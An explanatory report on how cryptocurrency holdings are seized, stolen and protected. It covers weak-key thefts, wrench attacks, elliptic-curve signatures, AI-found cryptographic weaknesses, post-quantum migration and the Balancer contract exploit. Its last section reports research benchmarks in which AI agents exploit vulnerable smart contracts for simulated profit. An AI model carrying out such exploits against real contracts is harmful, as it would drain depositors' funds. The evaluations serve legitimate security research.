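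The thief most likely got in because the keys were weak. A private key is safe because there are too many possible keys to try, but only if the software picks one at random from the full range. Some versions of Libbitcoin Explorer started from a 32-bit random number, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities. A computer testing a million a second would try them all in about 72 minutes. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39910* (2023), an entry in a Spanish government agency's catalogue of security flaws, records that thieves exploited the weakness in June and July 2023. The program's makers replied that their documentation had warned against using the affected command.

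The researchers who exposed the flaw, under the name Milk Sad, have since found many more such wallets, and Distrust's *Update #13* (2025) describes over 224,000 of them. In an earlier post, Distrust reported that huge sums had passed through a few dozen weak bitcoin wallets, and the researchers could not rule out a theft in December 2020. That fits when Chen's coins moved, and his lawyers cite the flaw. If they are right, the failure was in the software that chose the keys, and the signature mathematics worked as designed.

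A weak key does not show who the thief was, since anyone who noticed the flaw could have used it. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called the theft a likely "state-level hacker operation" led by the US. According to Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Orchestrating $13 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025), it argued that ordinary criminals would not have left the coins untouched for so long. This is weak evidence, because Lichtenstein was an ordinary criminal, and more than three-quarters of the Bitfinex coins were still there for investigators to seize over five years after he stole them. A private thief has a good reason to leave a hoard that large alone, since it is hard to sell without attracting attention.

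The coins left Chen's addresses, lay idle for more than three years and ended up with the US government. Nobody has shown publicly who took them in 2020 or how the government got control. American agents might have taken them from the thief in 2024, perhaps with the thief's cooperation, or the government might have held them since 2020. Chen's motion cites a government notice that dates the seizure to 23 July 2024. That date fits the coins' movements that summer but does not explain what happened in 2020. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Bloomberg that nobody could yet tell if hackers, an insider or a government had taken the coins.

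The forfeiture case may settle this. Chen, who denies the charges, has asked the judge to dismiss it and to make the government explain how it got the coins. Prosecutors answer that he has no standing to object. Cambodia extradited him to China in January 2026, so he is out of their reach. Dozens of others want the coins, including families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. They hold US court judgments against Iran and argue that LuBian mined the coins there, according to Christensen (2026). Prosecutors say the link to Iran is tenuous. In late March 2026, when the coins were worth about $9 billion, the judge had not yet decided who gets them.

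### Owners who will not or cannot sign

Prosecutors in the Bavarian town of Kempten had a wallet with more than 1,700 bitcoin but not its password. The owner, jailed for secretly installing mining software on other people's computers, served his whole sentence of more than two years without revealing it. A prosecutor told Reuters in 2021 that perhaps he didn't know it. German law does not let a court force a suspect to incriminate himself, so the prosecutors could do little beyond preventing him from spending the coins.

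Clifton Collins, an Irish cannabis grower, seems to have lost his keys by accident. He divided 6,000 bitcoin among 12 wallets, printed the keys on a sheet of paper and hid it in a fishing rod case. While he was in custody, his landlord cleared the house, and the contents went to a dump. An Irish court declared the coins forfeit in 2020, which gave the state legal title to them, but it could not spend them without the keys. In March 2026 the Irish authorities reportedly gained access to one of the wallets, which contained 500 bitcoin, with technical help from Europol.

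Other countries punish people who withhold their passwords. In Britain, refusing a formal demand for a password carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse. A British court can also order a convicted criminal to pay the value of his criminal gains, even if it doesn't know where his keys are. If the amount is above £1 million and he doesn't pay, he can serve up to 14 more years and still owe the money.

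American law is less settled. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2019 that the constitutional right against self-incrimination protects a suspect's password, but New Jersey's highest court ruled the other way about phone passcodes a year later. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer, spent more than four years in jail for refusing to decrypt two hard drives before a federal appeals court held in 2020 that a witness in his position could be jailed for at most 18 months. That limit has exceptions, and Tommy Thompson, a treasure hunter who would not reveal where 500 gold coins were, spent about nine years in jail for contempt. A judge ended the contempt order in 2025 because more jail was unlikely to make him talk.

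A prisoner with enough money may find it worthwhile to stay silent. At October 2026 prices, 1,700 bitcoin are worth about $140 million, so if he served two years for keeping them, he would gain $70 million a year. But he would gain this only if he could later spend the coins, and the police can watch their address on the ledger for the rest of his life.

### Robbery

Criminals who coerce an owner are not bound by time limits or rules against torture. Bitcoin users call robberies that rely on violence or threats "wrench attacks", after a cartoon in which a thief ignores a man's encryption and threatens him with a cheap wrench. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware wallet company Ledger, and his wife, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom in cryptocurrency. Police freed the couple and froze most of the ransom paid.

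The security firm CertiK verified 72 such attacks worldwide in 2025, up from 41 in 2024, with confirmed losses of about $41 million. France had the most attacks. The firm reportedly counted more than 30 in the first four months of 2026, which would be a faster pace than in 2025. These attacks are still rare compared with online theft. Chainalysis counted about 2,200 thefts from personal wallets for every attack CertiK verified in 2025. But the average confirmed loss in a physical attack was around $570,000, more than a hundred times the average for those thefts.

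The true number of attacks is certainly higher. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), a peer-reviewed study by Marilyne Ordekian and colleagues, drew on ten interviews with victims and experts, 146 news articles and 37 online forums. It found that victims often keep quiet because they fear a second attack. The attackers ranged from organised gangs to friends and relatives, and some victims had advanced security knowledge. Ordekian and colleagues also worried that criminals could use the identity records that exchanges must collect to find customers, and the bribed support staff at Coinbase leaked records of this kind.

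A multisignature wallet with keys in several cities can stop a victim from handing over all her coins in one evening. It protects the coins better than the victim, because a robber may not believe that she can't pay, or may hold her until the other signers approve the payment. It is less effective against a state, since a court can summon every signer within its territory.

### How far the keys resisted

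Publicly known seizures make the police look more successful than they are. An agency that recovers a billion dollars announces it, while one that never finds the owner, or finds him but can't open his wallet, usually announces nothing. The Kempten and Collins cases are well known partly because such failures are so rarely made public. Nobody has published a count of attempted seizures, so the known successes can't be turned into a success rate.

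The Binance theft is a useful check because the stolen coins drew attention from the first hour and would have done so whether or not anyone recovered them. In November 2026 the US moved to forfeit over $1.1 billion of them, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Wallets linked to the attack still held about twice that sum. The FBI knew the addresses and had named the culprits, but it could not arrest them in North Korea, so it could only wait for the coins to reach a firm or an issuer willing to stop them.

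There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a state forged a signature for a properly generated key. But the cryptography protected the owner only when the state couldn't reach him, or when he stayed silent and the law limited what a court could do about it. Otherwise it made seizure slower and more expensive. US agents took nine years to reach Zhong's popcorn tin, whereas a court can freeze a bank account in a day.

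That extra effort would matter most to a government that wanted to take everybody's coins, because it would have to find and search self-custodians one household at a time. To take coins held on exchanges, it would need only a single order to each firm.

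## The mathematics behind signatures, and what happens if it weakens

In every case so far, the thieves or agents needed the owner's key, or access to someone or something that could sign with it. An attacker who could compute a private key from its public key would need neither, nor any contact with the owner. In December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but did not say whether that included bitcoin's.

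### From private key to signature

Bitcoin's signatures use an elliptic curve called secp256k1. Its points are pairs of whole numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfy *y*² = *x*³ + 7, in arithmetic that wraps round at a huge prime number as a clock does at 12. A fixed rule "adds" any two points to give a third. Everybody starts from the same published point, *G*. The private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *kG*, the sum of *k* copies of *G*.

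A toy version wraps round at 223 and starts from *G* = (47, 71). Adding *G* to itself gives 2*G* = (36, 111), doubling that gives 4*G* = (194, 51), and doubling again gives 8*G* = (116, 55). Three doublings replace seven additions, and the same method computes a real public key in about 500 steps at most. Going backwards is much harder because the points follow no visible pattern, so someone who sees (116, 55) has to search for the 8. That search is easy on the toy curve, which has 20 possible keys, but bitcoin's curve has nearly 2^256.

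The best published general attack is faster than trying every key. The attacker computes many combinations of the two known points, *aG* + *bQ*, until two different combinations give the same point. Simple algebra then gives *k*. A match is likely after trying roughly the square root of the number of possible points, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. A 256-bit curve therefore takes about 2^128 steps to break. A billion computers, each taking a billion steps a second, would need about 11 trillion years.

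To sign, a wallet condenses the transaction into a number *h* and picks a fresh secret number *t*. It computes the point *tG*, whose *x*-coordinate is *r*, and then *s* = (*h* + *rk*)/*t*. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone can check it by computing (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*, which equals *tG* if the signer used the right *k*. The wallet must never reuse *t*, because two signatures with the same *t* reveal the private key. In 2013 thieves took coins from Android wallets whose faulty random number generator had repeated it. The flaw was in the software rather than the curve, as with the weak keys in the Prince Group case.

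No mathematician has proved that finding *k* must be hard. Confidence in the curve comes from decades in which nobody published a fast method.

### Which coins show their public keys

An attacker needs the public key, *Q*, to attack the curve. Most bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of *Q*, a fingerprint that nobody knows how to turn back into the key. The owner reveals *Q* when she spends, which also exposes any other coins she leaves at the same address.

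Some coins' public keys are already visible. Bitcoin's early software usually paid mining rewards directly to a public key, and Taproot addresses, introduced in 2021, also contain the key itself. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) puts the coins linked to Satoshi Nakamoto at about 1.1 million, all with visible keys. This is an estimate from patterns in early mining, since Nakamoto never published a list. EconoTimes has also reported that about 6.9 million bitcoin are exposed, roughly a third of all coins in existence.

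A hash protects a coin only until its owner tries to spend it. When Alice broadcasts a payment, she reveals her public key, and an attacker who computed her private key before a miner included the payment in a block could send out a rival payment with a higher fee. Blocks arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average, so an attack that took nine minutes would finish before the next block about 41% of the time.

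On 3 December 2026, 27 transactions moved 1,350 bitcoin of pre-2011 mining rewards to addresses that hide the public key behind a hash, according to EconoTimes. The timing and the safer addresses suggest that worried owners moved the coins, but a clever thief could have done the same.

A complete failure of the curve would endanger spendable coins, but it would not let an attacker rewrite old blocks, which the miners' accumulated work protects.

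### The quantum computer needed

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would find *k* quickly on a large enough quantum computer. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so error-prone that it takes many physical qubits to make one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of how large the computer must be have fallen quickly, mostly because of better algorithms and error correction.

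*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Craig Gidney, 2025) estimates that a quantum computer of that size could break RSA, another widely used system vulnerable to Shor's algorithm, in less than a week. In 2019, Gidney and a colleague had estimated that the attack would need 20 million qubits and take eight hours.

A smaller machine could break elliptic curves. Ryan Babbush and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. They withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check the claim without learning the details. Madelyn Cain and colleagues (2026) studied machines built from individual atoms, which are slower but need fewer qubits. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as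 few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, they estimated that 26,000 qubits could break such a curve in a few days. Both machines exist only as designs, and both estimates assume low error rates across the whole machine. In 2025 a Caltech group held about 6,100 atoms in a single array, which is far easier than computing with them.

How fast a machine can break keys affects who is at risk. Nakamoto's coins are probably split among about 22,000 keys, with 50 bitcoin at each. A machine that needed nine minutes per key could steal them all in four and a half months, while one that needed three days per key would need 180 years. A thief with the slower machine would do better to start with a large exchange that keeps thousands of coins under a few visible keys.

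*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Google brought its recommended deadline for replacing vulnerable cryptography forward to 2029. Google was responding to quantum computers, but the events at the end of the year raised the possibility of an attack that does not need one.

### The AI findings of November and December 2026

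On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which uses grids of points in many dimensions and is meant to resist quantum computers. An unreleased version of its AI model Claude had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. Sabin reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Bitcoin's current signatures do not use lattices, so the papers mattered mainly to people choosing their replacement.

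Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in current use, and that these, together with quantum computers, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a separate statement that they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither notice named a company or an algorithm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

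Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, then told the Financial Times that the discovery behind the warning was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public, but brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are.

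*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

This report is compatible with both the alarm and the reassurance, because a weakness can remove most of the work in an attack and still leave too much to carry out. If a hypothetical flaw cut an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^100, the billion computers described earlier would still need 40,000 years. If it cut the attack to 2^80 steps, they would need two weeks. Nobody has published a comparable step count for the real weaknesses.

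Press reports that the findings concern elliptic curves rest partly on an inference from the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list covers every curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, and does not mention RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the list that the common 256-bit curves P-256 and Curve25519 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies announced no leap in quantum hardware.

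Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might look the same without any new attack. That weakens Valsorda's case considerably. His case still has some support, because the advisory allows 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems even though, by the usual estimates, it is easier to break than a 256-bit curve. But the NSA may have been making allowance for old equipment.

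Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, has more direct knowledge because his company received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." This is broader than Valsorda's reading and may be a precaution, since it covers almost everything the new standards replace.

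Nobody with access to the findings has said publicly whether they affect secp256k1. Valsorda does not discuss this curve, which is the same size as the ones that worry him but has a different equation. A weakness common to all 256-bit curves would affect bitcoin, but one that depends on a particular equation might not.

### Replacement signatures

Post-quantum signatures use different mathematics from elliptic curves. Most of the smaller ones use lattices. Others are larger but use only hash functions, which bitcoin already relies on, so they add few new mathematical assumptions that could fail.

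| Scheme | Basis | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Combined size relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's newer signatures (Schnorr) | Elliptic curve | 32 | 64 | 1 |
| Falcon-512 | Lattice | 897 | 666 | 16 times |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattice | 1,312 | 2,420 | 39 times |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash | 32 | 7,856 | 82 times |

Every node has to receive, check and store this data. A bitcoin block today has room for about 8,200 simple transfers, each with one source and one destination. It would hold fewer than 1,000 with ML-DSA-44 and fewer than 500 with SLH-DSA-128s, even though signature data counts at a quarter of the normal rate towards the size limit. Bitcoin's users would have to accept higher fees, allow larger blocks or find a way to compress the signatures.

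The day after the agencies' warning, nine bitcoin developers said they would make post-quantum signatures their top priority. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026), they promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for a signature scheme, its integration into bitcoin's scripting language and at least one new kind of address. They know of no concrete attack and have no private information about the AI findings. After the drafts are published, the public has to review them and users have to adopt the change. Taproot, the last big upgrade, took almost four years from first proposal to activation.

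Ethereum needs a larger upgrade. Its users normally keep one account for years, so the first payment they sign reveals the public key for everything left in it. Its validators use a different elliptic-curve scheme, a form of pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list. The Ethereum Foundation set up a post-quantum team in January 2026 and later gave 2029 as a target for upgrading the core protocol. It plans to give validators hash-based signatures, with compact proofs that combine thousands of them, and to let each account choose its own signature scheme. Account holders would then need more time to switch.

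### Moving every coin

New signatures protect only the coins that owners move to new addresses. Bitcoin has roughly 170 million unspent payments, and each needs a signature to move. If blocks carried only simple transfers, the network could move about 1.2 million a day and finish in 144 days. At half a million transactions a day, closer to normal traffic, it would take about 11 months. If ordinary payments continued and left only a quarter of each block for the migration, the 144 days would become 19 months.

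Owners could save space by moving many payments in one transaction, but this would reveal to analysts which addresses belong together. Jamie Pont and colleagues calculated in *Downtime Required for Bitcoin Quantum-Safety* (2024) that the move would take at least 76 days with no other traffic. The large new signatures barely affect these figures, because owners would authorize the move with their old, small signatures.

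Most of the value could move much faster, because a large share of the 170 million payments are worth less than a dollar, and many are worth less than the fee to move them. All 22,000 payments held by Nakamoto could move in about four blocks, or 40 minutes, if Nakamoto is alive, still has the keys and wants to sign. Agreeing on new rules and reaching the owners would delay the migration more than limited block space would.

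### Coins whose owners do not move

Some owners will never move their coins, because they have died, lost their keys or stopped paying attention. The network could leave those coins for whoever first breaks the curve to steal, or it could adopt a rule that rejects the old signatures after a deadline. That rule would freeze the coins, even for an owner who turned up later with the right key.

Jameson Lopp and colleagues published a plan for a freeze in July 2025. About three years after new addresses became available, nodes would reject payments to the old kinds of address. Two years later, they would also reject the old signatures. A possible third stage would let owners recover frozen coins by proving they had the backup word list behind a key. Nakamoto could not use this stage because Nakamoto's keys are older than word lists.

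Opponents regard a freeze as confiscation. Michael Saylor, the chairman of Strategy, a company with a very large bitcoin holding, had earlier suggested phasing out vulnerable signatures and permanently keeping unmoved coins out of circulation. Cory Klippsten, who runs the bitcoin company Swan, used the phrase "coin confiscation" about those remarks. *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026) reports that Saylor has since said he endorses no freeze, and that the investment firm Strive and the stablecoin issuer Tether also oppose freezing Nakamoto's coins. The opponents have a good argument about motives, because freezing 1.1 million coins would remove over 5% of the supply and make everyone else's coins scarcer, so the people adopting the rule would profit from it.

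Supporters reply that the owners will lose the coins anyway once someone can forge the signatures. A freeze would at least keep them from a thief, who might be a hostile state and might sell them all. At $46,500 each, Nakamoto's coins are worth about $51 billion, eight times what the Binance thieves took.

Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the competing network Cardano, goes further, arguing that no policy could stop a sufficiently advanced quantum computer from taking the coins. He is wrong about freezes, because nodes that had adopted the rule would reject the thief's transaction even if its old-style signature were valid. The thief could spend the coins only on a rival network that had refused the freeze. Hoskinson is right if the community never agrees to a freeze, or agrees too late.

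Timing is also the weak point in Saylor's present position. Before any compulsory change, he wants reproducible, independently verified proof that someone can forge old signatures in practice. That standard makes it hard to take away an owner's rights, but a thief with a working attack would have good reason to hide it. The first proof might be a theft, and even the fastest migration would then take months.

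Hourglass, a compromise proposed in 2025, would limit how quickly anyone could spend the oldest exposed coins. It would allow one such payment per block, so emptying Nakamoto's 22,000 addresses would take at least five months. This would soften the effect on the price but wouldn't make the coins any safer for their owner.

A freeze is harshest on living owners who can't yet move their coins, such as a prisoner or an heir who has not found the keys. They would lose the coins on a date announced years ahead, whereas without a freeze they would keep them until someone breaks the elliptic curve, and perhaps longer if thieves target other coins first. The case for a freeze therefore depends on how likely the curve is to be broken before these owners can move their coins, and the people who know most about that are not publishing what they know.

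### A price fall with every coin in place

On 7 December 2026 bitcoin traded at about $46,500. It had fallen 20% in a week and more than 40% since early September, according to *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026). There were about 20 million coins, so the week's fall erased roughly $230 billion of market value, more than 35 times what the Binance thieves took. No one had reported a forged bitcoin signature, and owners still had all their coins.

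The AI warnings cannot account for the whole fall. The price had been sliding for months before the agencies issued them, and the Binance theft came in between. Rumours that an AI had broken RSA, which now look exaggerated, were also circulating before the warnings. After the joint statement of 5 December, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

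Geoff Kendrick, an analyst at Standard Chartered, expects bitcoin's share of the digital asset market to shrink until investors believe it has dealt with the risks from AI and quantum computers. Brent Donnelly of the research firm Spectra Markets told Reuters that hacked bank deposits "will still be there tomorrow", whereas cryptocurrency might not. Banks also use RSA and elliptic curves, so a flaw in either could let thieves into their systems. But a bank can cancel a fraudulent transfer and correct the customer's balance, while bitcoin's nodes would accept a forged signature as the owner's.

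## Contract code: when the program itself gives the assets away

A smart contract can lose everything it holds even if every private key stays safe. The contract has an address on the ledger, as Alice and Bob do, but that address has no key, and only the contract's code can move the assets there. If the code contains a mistake, an attacker may be able to take the assets with transactions signed with his own key. Owners lose less in total to such flaws than to stolen keys, but keeping keys safe does not protect against them.

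### How a program holds money

Suppose Alice deposits ten ether in a contract that runs a savings pool. The ledger credits the ether to the contract's address, and the contract records her balance as ten. To get the ether back, she signs a transaction that calls the contract's withdrawal function. Each node runs the function, which looks up her balance, subtracts ten and sends her the ether.

Suppose the programmer forgot the subtraction. Alice could withdraw ten ether repeatedly until she had taken everyone else's. Nodes would accept each withdrawal because her signature is genuine and the payment follows the code, and they have no record of what the programmer meant. The loss would be permanent unless the network's participants intervened, as they did after the thefts from The DAO in 2016 and Cetus in 2025.

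Real mistakes are harder to spot, but attackers are well placed to find them. Anyone can call a contract's public functions, in any order and with any inputs. The source code is often public, and an attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the ledger until the theft works.

### Balancer, November 2025

Balancer is an exchange made of smart contracts. Depositors put two or more kinds of token into a pool, and customers swap one for another at a price set by a formula. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained Balancer pools on nine blockchains.

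A customer can name the exact amount he wants to take out, and the contract works out what he must pay in. It can calculate only in whole numbers, so it has to round. The usual rule is to round in the pool's favour, so the customer pays a tiny fraction too much. According to *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) by Certora, a company that writes proofs about contract code, Balancer's code broke this rule at one step by rounding down the amount leaving the pool. Customers then paid slightly too little.

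The error was smaller than the smallest unit of a token, and one ether contains a billion billion such units. Balancer's programmers knew about it and wrote in a code comment that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work for the auditing company OpenZeppelin, found an earlier version of the comment, which said there would be no rounding error unless a later contract changed how the code converted amounts. In July and September 2021, Balancer's developers added new kinds of pool that changed this conversion. The flaw stayed in public code for about four years before an attacker worked out how to make the error matter. In April 2025, Certora had warned that rounding mistakes of this size had already cost such services more than $100 million.

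Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) estimated the theft from Balancer at $128 million on the day it happened. Balancer's review later put the theft at $121.1 million, of which friendly hackers and emergency measures protected or recovered $45.7 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. That left about $75 million missing. The total of over $125 million in BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) includes losses at other projects that had copied Balancer's code. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) reports that the company behind the exchange is closing, though the exchange will continue.

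Four auditing firms had reviewed Balancer's code, each looking at different parts. OpenZeppelin finished its second audit ten days before the developers added the type of pool that lost the most. Trail of Bits, another of the auditors, writes in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that it reported the same rounding problem in a different kind of pool in October 2021, but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it and marked its severity "undetermined". In September 2022 it reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but that review did not cover the library of mathematical functions involved.

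These firms have reputations to protect, and each explains why the flaw fell outside its work. But their accounts are consistent, and no firm seems to have been assigned to check how the old code behaved in the new pools. Audits do catch serious flaws within their scope. Trail of Bits listed 21 issues in Balancer's next version, v3, including three that could have let someone drain its central vault. The November attack did not affect v3.

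### Keys that can change the code

Normally, nobody can edit a contract once it is on the ledger, so developers who want the option of repairing one split it in two. A "proxy" contract holds the assets at a fixed address and passes each call to a second contract, which contains the working code. Whoever holds the administrator's key can then point the proxy at new code.

The key used to upgrade a contract can also point it at code that pays everything to the administrator, or to a thief who has stolen the key. Depositors who chose a contract to avoid trusting a company therefore have to trust whoever holds its upgrade key. Bybit's signers unknowingly approved this kind of change to their wallet.

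Some developers keep only the power to pause a contract, and only temporarily. Balancer could pause its pools for a limited period after launch, so depositors would not have to trust the company with that power forever. When the attack came, Balancer paused the pools it could, but "many were outside the pause window", according to its statement, quoted by FXStreet (2025).

Another compromise, which Drift lacked, is a mandatory delay before any upgrade takes effect. Depositors who dislike the upgrade can withdraw during the delay, but publishing a repair in advance may show attackers where the flaw is.

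Token issuers can have similar powers. StakeWise issues a token backed by staked ether. After the Balancer theft, it destroyed about $19 million of these tokens in the attacker's wallets, according to CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*. That helped the victims, but everyone else who holds the token depends on StakeWise using this power only against thieves.

### How AI systems do as attackers

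Several teams have tested AI agents (models that can run programs and use tools on their own) against contracts with known flaws. The agents work on test blockchains or private copies of a real ledger, so nobody loses money.

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Each agent started with the contract's source code and a million coins, and had an hour to increase its balance by at least a tenth of a coin. With eight attempts per contract, the models together robbed 207 contracts of $550 million in simulated money. The three best models succeeded with 19 of the 34 contracts whose real thefts came after the models' training data ended, and took up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum. Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model, robbed 13 of the 20 contracts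 that postdated its own training data.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark that also tests defence. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built EVMbench from 117 serious flaws, most of them reported in public auditing competitions. Agents must find the flaws in a contract's source code, exploit them on a small test blockchain, or repair the code without breaking it. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on exploitation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that the best scores at launch, on a slightly larger set of flaws, were 45.6% for finding and 41.5% for repair.

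In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) doubted that these scores would carry over to real thefts. They collected 22 thefts that happened after every model they tested had been released. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases graded for it. Five agents then tried to carry out each of the 22 thefts at a profit, with up to six hours per theft, and all 110 attempts failed. The agents spent most of the time reading code and querying the ledger without settling on a plan.

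*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tested AI agents on 541 real thefts from nine blockchains. For detection, an agent received little more than the contract's address and had to name both the faulty function and the type of flaw. For exploitation, it received that answer and had to write a working attack, and was scored on how much it took as a share of what the real thief took. For repair, it also received the original attack transaction and had to write new code that blocked the attack while past legitimate transactions still worked. GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on repair. Its simulated thefts took $57.4 million across 200 contracts and cost $2.39 per contract.

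The strongest result comes from Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which reports an updated version of the December test on 12 contracts whose thefts were reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money. The next-best model took about $20 million.

| Test | Cases | Finding | Exploiting | Repairing |
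|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, December 2025 | 20 thefts after Opus 4.5's training data | Not scored | 65% | Not tested |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 117 to 120 audit findings | 45.6% | 71% | 41.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 new thefts | 65% | 0% | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 new thefts | Not scored | 100% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 541 thefts | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

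Exploitation scores range from 0% to 100%, and better models explain only part of this range. Opus 4.5 robbed 13 of 20 contracts in the December test, while its successor, Opus 4.6, robbed none of 22 in Peng and colleagues' March test, so the test conditions must matter a great deal. Agents in the December test had eight attempts and a million coins, whereas those in the March test had to obtain the tokens they needed and mostly got one attempt. Agents in CyberChainBench already knew where the flaw was, so their 43.7% score does not measure the ability to carry out a theft from start to finish.

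All these scores come from models released by the spring of 2026, and newer ones are probably better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in a browser engine. In May, Mythos Preview had gained full control in only 21 of that test's 41 cases. Browser flaws differ from contract flaws, but attacking either kind requires reading code patiently and trying repeatedly.

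### Training data and simulated profit

A model may do well on an old theft because its training data included reports of that theft. OpenZeppelin (2026) raised this objection to EVMbench, since most of the contract flaws it tests appear in public reports that predate the models' training cutoffs. OpenZeppelin also found four flaws labelled "high-severity" in the benchmark that were not exploitable, so an agent that correctly ignored them would have lost marks.

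Huang and colleagues compared scores on thefts before 2025 with scores on later ones, which they treated as unseen. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%, and its exploitation score from 44.9% to 38.8%. This suggests that remembering a theft helps a model more with naming the flaw than with writing the attack. But OpenZeppelin gives training cut-offs of May and August 2025 for two of the models in CyberChainBench, so their training data probably included some of the supposedly unseen thefts, and the true effect of memory could be larger. Memory cannot easily explain Mythos Preview's result, because all 12 thefts were reported after its training cut-off, though 12 is a small number.

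The simulated takings are also a poor guide to what a thief would earn, because the researchers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable, while a real thief has to pay to search many that are not. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694. A full search with the cheaper model, GPT-5, cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218.

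That profit is tiny, but the flaws were real. Four days after the agents found one of them, a human attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. Most of the cost went on contracts where the agents found nothing, so choosing targets better would reduce it. The number of tokens (units of text) that Claude models needed for a successful attack also fell by roughly two-thirds over four generations. The value of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held rather than how complex the attack was, so finding a flaw in one large contract could pay for many failed searches.

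A simulator also leaves out rivals. On one blockchain, the operator of an automated trading program intercepted about $12 million of the Balancer theft and promised to return it, according to CertiK. An AI agent whose attack worked perfectly in simulation could lose its takings in the same way.

### Why repair lags behind attack

The gap in CyberChainBench between 43.7% for exploits and 23.4% for repairs partly reflects the scoring. An attack earns partial credit for taking some of the money, but a repair earns nothing unless it stops the attack without affecting honest customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of attacks but passed in only 1.1% of cases, because almost all its repairs also blocked legitimate transactions. The test can also pass a flawed repair, since it replays one known attack and a thief could try a variation.

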